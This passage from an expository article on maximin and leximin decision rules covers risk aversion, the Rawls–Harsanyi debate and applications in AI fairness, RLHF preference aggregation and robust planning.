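The main reason for repairing maximin was to avoid weakly dominated acts, and neither of these acts dominates the other. A more modest repair would take the acts maximin selects and discard only those that another act weakly dominates. This would rule out the bad choices that maximin allows, while leaving the chooser free to take the risky act. But it would leave the two jobs tied once the heart condition is added to the table as a state, even though that state gives no reason to change the choice.

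### How extreme is it?

For someone who has probabilities, "extreme risk aversion" can have an exact meaning. Suppose that outcomes are amounts of money, that the chooser gives all *n* states equal probability, and that she prefers the act with the lowest value of

exp(−*ra*₁) + exp(−*ra*₂) + … + exp(−*ra*ₙ)

The positive number *r* measures her aversion to risk. Low outcomes contribute the largest terms, and they make up more of the total as *r* grows. Acts A = (0, 5, 9) and B = (0, 2, 20) from the first section show the effect.

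| *r* | Total for A | Total for B | Preferred act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.013 | 1.954 | B |
| 0.3 | 1.290 | 1.551 | A |

The preference changes just below *r* = 0.125. Above that value the chooser agrees with leximin, which ranks A first.

The same happens with any two acts that leximin ranks unequally. Suppose *a* ranks above *b*, and their sorted lists first differ at place *k*. The terms before *k* are equal and cancel out. What is left of *b*'s total includes exp(−*rb*ₖ). What is left of *a*'s total consists of *m* = *n* − *k* + 1 terms, none of them larger than exp(−*ra*ₖ). So *a* has the lower total whenever

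*r* > ln(*m*) / (*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ)

In the one-cent example, two places remain and the difference is $0.01, so *r* has to be above about 69. Someone that averse to risk would pay less than a cent for an even chance of winning a million dollars. Halving the difference doubles the *r* required, so no single value of *r* gives the leximin ranking for every pair of acts. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) states more generally that no function that gives each list of utilities a single score can reproduce the leximin ranking, though some can approximate it.

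One large enough *r* covers every pair if there are finitely many acts, but the approximation can fail if there are infinitely many. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, prove that the option minimising this sum approaches leximin's choice as *r* grows if the options form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners. They also construct a set of options for which it stays well away from leximin's choice, however large *r* becomes. The two lowest outcomes always get close to leximin's quickly, so any lasting gap is in the third-lowest outcome or higher ones.

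Using a different family of utility functions, Arrow shows that the value of an act approaches its lowest outcome as risk aversion increases without limit, so infinite risk aversion gives maximin. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) notes that at this limit the chooser is indifferent between two lotteries with the same worst outcome. Maximin's ties therefore result from infinite risk aversion. When leximin prefers one of two acts, every chooser whose risk aversion is finite but high enough shares that preference.

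The equal probabilities matter too. Leximin prefers (6, 0) to (0, 5) because 6 is more than 5. But if the second state has a probability of 0.9, a very risk-averse chooser prefers (0, 5), which yields 0 with a probability of only 0.1. Leximin therefore matches extreme risk aversion combined with equal probabilities, even though its followers claim to have no probabilities for the states.

These calculations treat outcomes as money. Arrow objects that in Harsanyi's theory the utilities already reflect people's aversion to risk. If so, applying maximin or leximin to those utilities adds more caution than ordinary risk aversion can justify.

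### When caution is reasonable

Rawls never recommended maximin for every choice, and he gives a counterexample of his own. One act yields 0 or *n*, and another yields 1/*n* or 1. Maximin and leximin pick the second act for every *n* above 0, but Rawls thinks that this becomes irrational once *n* is large enough. In his view, maximin is plausible when three conditions hold, which he takes from the economist William Fellner:

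- The chooser has reason to discount any estimate of the probabilities.
- She cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other acts have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

The choice between the two jobs meets only the third of Rawls's conditions for using maximin, because the chooser can look up how often planes crash and cares a great deal about having the better job. Rawls later agreed with Harsanyi that maximin would be irrational as a general rule. Harsanyi maintains that even where maximin leads to sensible choices, it does so only because maximizing expected utility would lead to much the same choices.

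In later work Rawls relied mainly on the second and third conditions. The people in the original position, who choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be, act as trustees for citizens' basic rights and liberties. His principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, and the alternatives might lead to something intolerable. On this account, the trustees are cautious because of what they have to protect, not because they unusually dislike uncertainty. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, adds that maximin is simple enough to be an obvious point of agreement, and that people generally expect prudence from those who decide on others' behalf.

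But the second condition weakens the case for a tie-break. Suppose two acts guarantee the same satisfactory minimum. If the chooser cares nothing about gains above it, she has no reason to prefer either act, even if one weakly dominates the other. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2021* (2021) objects that everyone cares at least a little, because Rawls's primary goods are by definition things that everyone wants. If she does care a little, she has a reason to avoid the dominated act, but still no reason to prefer an extra cent in the second-worst outcome to an extra $10,000 in the third-worst. Her minimum is satisfactory under either act, so she can reasonably take the riskier one.

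A tie-break makes more sense when the worst outcome is a disaster that no act can prevent. The chooser with a possible heart condition can set that state aside and apply Rawls's conditions to the other two. If she has no idea how likely a crash is, would be content with the poor job and finds the thought of dying in a crash intolerable, the conditions favour New York, as leximin does. But leximin gives absolute priority to the lower place in every comparison, including one between $1 and $1.01, where she has nothing serious to lose. A satisfactory minimum can justify caution about outcomes below it, but not an equally strict priority at every level above it.

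### Can anyone avoid probabilities?

Harsanyi supports his claim that nobody can do without probabilities by offering a choice between two bets. One pays $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election, and the other pays $100 if the candidate doesn't. Refusing both would be irrational, since either gives a free chance of $100. Anyone who takes the first bet is treating the candidate's chance of winning as at least one half, and anyone who takes the second is treating it as at most one half. He concludes that a follower of maximin likewise acts as though the worst possibility had a probability of one or nearly one, and that she is responsible for the results even if she never thought about probabilities.

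Leximin ranks the two bets equally, which fits giving the candidate a 50% chance of winning. But it also ranks a certain $1 above either bet. If the chooser values money in proportion to its amount, she takes the $1 over the first bet only if she gives the candidate at most a 1% chance of winning, and over the second only if she gives the candidate at most a 1% chance of losing. No probabilities fit both choices, because the two chances must add up to 100%. A single set of probabilities can explain both choices only if $100 is worth at most twice as much to her as $1, which is again a form of extreme risk aversion.

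Harsanyi's description is more accurate if the weights attach to positions in the list of outcomes, sorted from worst to best, rather than to states. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* describes a rule that gives the lowest outcome a weight of 1, the next a weight of α, the next α², and so on. As α shrinks towards 0, nearly all the weight falls on the worst outcome and the ranking approaches leximin. When α is 0, all the weight falls there and the rule is maximin. These weights aren't probabilities, since the state with the largest weight can change from one act to another.

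Many people also make choices that don't fit any single set of probabilities, as Peres illustrates with a version of Daniel Ellsberg's paradox. One urn holds 51 red balls and 49 white ones. Another holds 100 red and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people choose to draw from the first urn when red wins $10, and again when white wins $10. The first choice suggests they think the second urn has fewer than 51 red balls, and the second that it has fewer than 49 white ones. But Harsanyi's claim is about rational choosers, so he could call this pattern a mistake.

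Other Bayesians say that a rational person can always assign probabilities, even with no evidence. According to crazy88, they start from an "ignorance prior", a probability to use when nothing else is available. Schwarz argues that doing without probabilities leads to terrible decisions. In Schwarz's example, two people find a plastic bag in a park. One offers the other a million pounds unless the bag holds a red tetrahedron bearing three particular letters in green, in which case the other person must pay a penny. Maximin and leximin both require refusing the offer, because losing a penny is worse than losing nothing.

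A defender of leximin can reply that this isn't a decision under ignorance, because anyone can tell that the bag almost certainly doesn't contain such an object. But people can also tell that most bridges won't collapse and most planes won't crash. If knowing that much makes leximin inapplicable, the rule is only for choosers who can't even say that a bizarre possibility is unlikely.

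## Leximin in the decision rules of artificial agents

AI researchers use maximin and leximin to compare lists of numbers. The numbers may measure how well a plan satisfies several constraints, meets several objectives, or serves several people. The choice is a decision under ignorance only if the numbers in each list are the values of one act's outcomes in different states.

### The drowning effect

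In a flexible constraint problem, a program looks for a solution that satisfies several constraints as far as possible, and the degree to which it satisfies each one is rated from 0 to 1. These degrees are often rough judgements that give only an order, so it makes sense to rate a solution by its least satisfied constraint. But if one constraint can't be satisfied well, its low degree determines the rating of every solution, even when some solutions satisfy the other constraints better. Researchers call this the drowning effect.

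Fortemps and Pirlot give an example in which five workers must each be given one of five tasks. The numbers measure how much each worker likes each task, although the program treats them like constraints.

| Worker | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
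| 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Worker 1 never gets more than 0.4, so no assignment has a higher minimum. Three assignments that reach it are:

- *a* = (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6)
- *b* = (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7)
- *c* = (0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6)

Maximin ties all three, even though nobody is worse off under *b* or *c* than under *a*, and two workers are better off. Leximin ranks *c* first, *b* second and *a* last. It puts *c* above *b* because *c*'s sorted list ends in 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, while *b*'s ends in 0.6, 0.7, 0.7. The protective criterion also puts *a* last but ties *b* and *c*, because they differ only for workers 3 and 5, and the lower of those two workers' values is 0.6 under both assignments.

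### One place at a time

A program can find a leximin optimum by repeating a maximin search, a method that Fortemps and Pirlot credit to Dubois and Fortemps. It first finds the highest possible minimum and keeps only the solutions that reach it. Among those, it maximises the second-lowest value, then the third-lowest, and so on. This avoids having to list every solution and sort its values, which a program usually can't do.

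There are 120 ways to assign the five tasks, and six of them have a minimum of 0.4. All six have 0.5 in second place and 0.6 in third, so the next two steps eliminate nothing. The fourth step leaves only *b* and *c*, which have 0.7 in fourth place, and the fifth selects *c*.

Each step can itself be a hard problem. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) shows how to find leximin solutions using algorithms that maximise total utility, and *Fairly Wired* (2025) develops an approximation for dividing electricity. Both apply leximin to the utilities of different people.

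### When the first place is an estimate

When leximin is applied by optimising one position at a time, any error in the first position carries into all the later ones. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* for models that make predictions about people. They applied the rule to the error rates of demographic groups, minimising the highest group error first, then the second-highest, and so on. As far as they knew, nobody had studied leximin before in a setting where a program must estimate the values it compares from data.

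The example has two models and three groups. The program may also choose between the models at random for each prediction, which averages their error rates.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Second | 0.502 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Even mixture | 0.501 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The first model alone achieves a highest error of 0.5, so it is the exact solution. Suppose the program overestimates the lowest achievable value by 0.001 and accepts any highest error up to 0.501. The even mixture then qualifies, and the second step selects it because it lowers the second-highest error from 0.5 to 0.25. Group 3's error rises from 0 to 0.25. For any estimation error, however small, there are two models that produce the same jump.

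The mixture isn't clearly worse, since group 2 gains as much as group 3 loses. But because leximin is discontinuous, a tiny mistake about group 1 has determined which of those two groups bears the errors. The highest error, which maximin minimizes, changes by only 0.001.

Diana and colleagues respond by requiring only approximate fairness. A model is approximately fair if it is nearly optimal at every place for some choice of small tolerances, so both the first model and the mixture pass. They prove that, with enough data from each group, a model that is approximately fair on the training data is also approximately fair in the population.

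They also had to reformulate the steps. Suppose two models have group errors of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Each has a second-highest error of 0, but an even mixture of the two has 0.25, so a limit on the second-highest error may allow both models and forbid their mixture. Standard optimisation methods can't easily handle such limits. The algorithm therefore limits the sum of the errors of every pair of groups, then of every three, and so on. Once the highest error is fixed, minimising the largest pair sum also minimises the second-highest error. With 20 groups there are more than a million limits on sums, but the algorithm can find the most violated one by sorting the groups by error.

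A simpler remedy is to treat nearly equal numbers as tied, but this can produce cycles. Suppose higher numbers are better, differences below 0.01 count as ties, and three acts have the outcomes P = (0.500, 0.9), Q = (0.508, 0.7) and R = (0.516, 0.6), sorted from worst to best. P beats Q and Q beats R on the second-worst outcome, but R beats P on the worst. One can avoid the cycle by keeping every act whose worst outcome is within 0.01 of the best minimum available, then comparing second-worst outcomes. This rule selects Q, but it selects P if R is no longer available.

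Leximin is still used for fairness between groups. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses it to choose between prediction models that tie on the lowest relative improvement for any group.

### Training language models on people's preferences

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. Since people disagree, *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) estimates a separate reward for each group and trains the model to maximise the lowest group's expected reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This objective is maximin over people, and apart from the penalty, it does not depend on how well the model serves anyone above the lowest group.

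*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that this method performs significantly worse when some groups supply much less data than others. Leximin would have the same estimation problem, because it starts with the same comparison.

Training on the minimum reward doesn't always produce the best result for the worst-served group. *APPA* (2026) compares it with an adaptive rule for combining the groups' rewards. On one set of questions, the adaptive rule gave the worst-served group an alignment score of about 0.81 to 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 before training. Training on the minimum made the groups' scores similar, but the lowest score was consistently lower than under the adaptive rule. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also finds that an adaptive rule matches or beats the minimum, average and maximum for the worst-served group.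 Neither study tests leximin, which could help only if the minimum were already the right thing to compare first.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) lists six axioms for combining people's rewards, including monotonicity, a form of the strong Pareto principle that rules out maximin, and continuity, which rules out leximin. No rule that always gives priority to the worst-off can satisfy both axioms, as the earlier example of a jump at the limit showed.

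Some training methods are lexicographic but don't use leximin. *SPA* (2025) puts objectives in a fixed order, for example harmlessness before helpfulness. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, and another scores 0.8 for both. The fixed order favours the first model because it scores higher for harmlessness, whereas leximin would favour the second because its lowest score is higher. Leximin ignores which objective a score belongs to.

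### Choosing a greeting

Research on representing knowledge in software comes closer to decisions under ignorance. Marković, Vandevelde and colleagues (2023), in *An epistemic logic for modeling decisions in the context of incomplete knowledge*, list leximin among the criteria a system could use when the actual state is unknown. In their example, a program has to address someone as "Mr", "Mrs" or "Ms", and a correct greeting scores 1.

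| Greeting | Single woman | Married woman | Single man | Married man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mrs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mr | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Marković and colleagues apply maximin to the case where the program's information shows that the person is a man but not whether he is married. Maximin selects "Mr", which is correct in both remaining states.

If the program doesn't know the person's gender either, maximin ties all three greetings at 0. Leximin selects "Mr", because it is correct in two states and each of the others is correct in only one. But this choice depends on how the table divides the states, as Alice's choice of concert did. If we merge the two columns for men, each greeting is correct in one state and leximin ties them as well.

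Economists have also applied leximin to states. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) considers a designer choosing a mechanism, such as the rules of an auction, and lists the mechanism's expected payoff in each state. It proves that any mechanism meeting a condition called proper robustness is leximin optimal.

### Planning for the worst case

Maximin over states is standard in robust planning. An agent moves through a series of situations, and each action leads to the next situation with some probability. In a robust problem, the agent knows only a set of possible values for these probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the aim as maximizing the worst-case return over this set. A policy, which tells the agent what to do in each situation, is thus an act, and each possible assignment of the probabilities is a state.

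Ties are common enough to need a rule, though the rule may be arbitrary. The algorithm in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) breaks ties during its calculations by the order in which the user listed the actions. At the end, it allows any of the tied actions.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which an agent must cross a grid in as few steps as possible but sometimes slips and stays where it is. The agent can move in each direction by either of two actions. One has a fixed probability *p* of slipping, while the other's probability lies somewhere between *q* and *p*. The worst case is *p* for both, so maximin ranks them equally, although the second action is never more likely to slip and may be less likely to.

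They ran PRISM, a widely used planning tool, on grids of three sizes and varied how often the better action came first in the list. The table shows the percentage of positions where PRISM chose the better action.

| Positions | Never listed first | Listed first in half | Always listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.9% | 59.6% | 89.9% |
| 900 | 23.3% | 62.0% | 87.4% |
| 10,000 | 21.2% | 39.3% | 85.4% |

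Abate and colleagues then broke maximin's ties by selecting the tied policies with the most favourable best case. This rule, min-then-max, chose the better action in every position. It roughly doubled the running time on the smallest grid and added about 11% on the largest.

If min-then-max selects a single policy, that policy is not weakly dominated, because any policy that dominated it would have at least as good a worst case and best case, and so would have tied with it or beaten it. If several policies tie, one may be weakly dominated by another. The full algorithm then compares how quickly their returns improve as the probabilities move away from the worst case, and how slowly they fall as the probabilities move away from the best case.

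Leximin doesn't apply directly to this grid, because the slipping probability can take any value between *q* and *p*, so there is no second-worst value. The rate of improvement near the worst case is a natural substitute. In a second set of grid tests, Abate and colleagues used that rate as the only tie-break. This method also found the better action everywhere, and it added less than 10% to the running time. The tests don't show which tie-break is better when neither policy dominates the other, which is the case where min-then-max and leximin can disagree.

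### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that plans for the worst case among hypotheses about how the world works. The agent assigns each hypothesis a probability, which it updates as it learns. It considers only the most probable hypotheses, enough to cover a fixed share of the total probability, such as 95%, and follows the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of them is highest. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before.

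Cohen and Hutter's agent uses maximin without leximin and breaks ties arbitrarily. But it can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose the action. It does so if the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, and always if the highest worst-case value is 0. Since rewards can't be negative, every policy then has a worst-case value of 0, and maximin ties them all. The agent doesn't need a tie-break in that case because the mentor chooses.

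Ties above 0 remain, and an arbitrary choice among them could select a weakly dominated policy. Leximin would prevent this, but it would count each hypothesis once regardless of its probability, so two versions of the same idea would count twice. Because this agent already has probabilities for its hypotheses, it would do better to choose the tied policy with the highest expected reward across the hypotheses it is considering. That would also avoid weakly dominated policies, and splitting a hypothesis into two versions that shared its probability would not change the choice.
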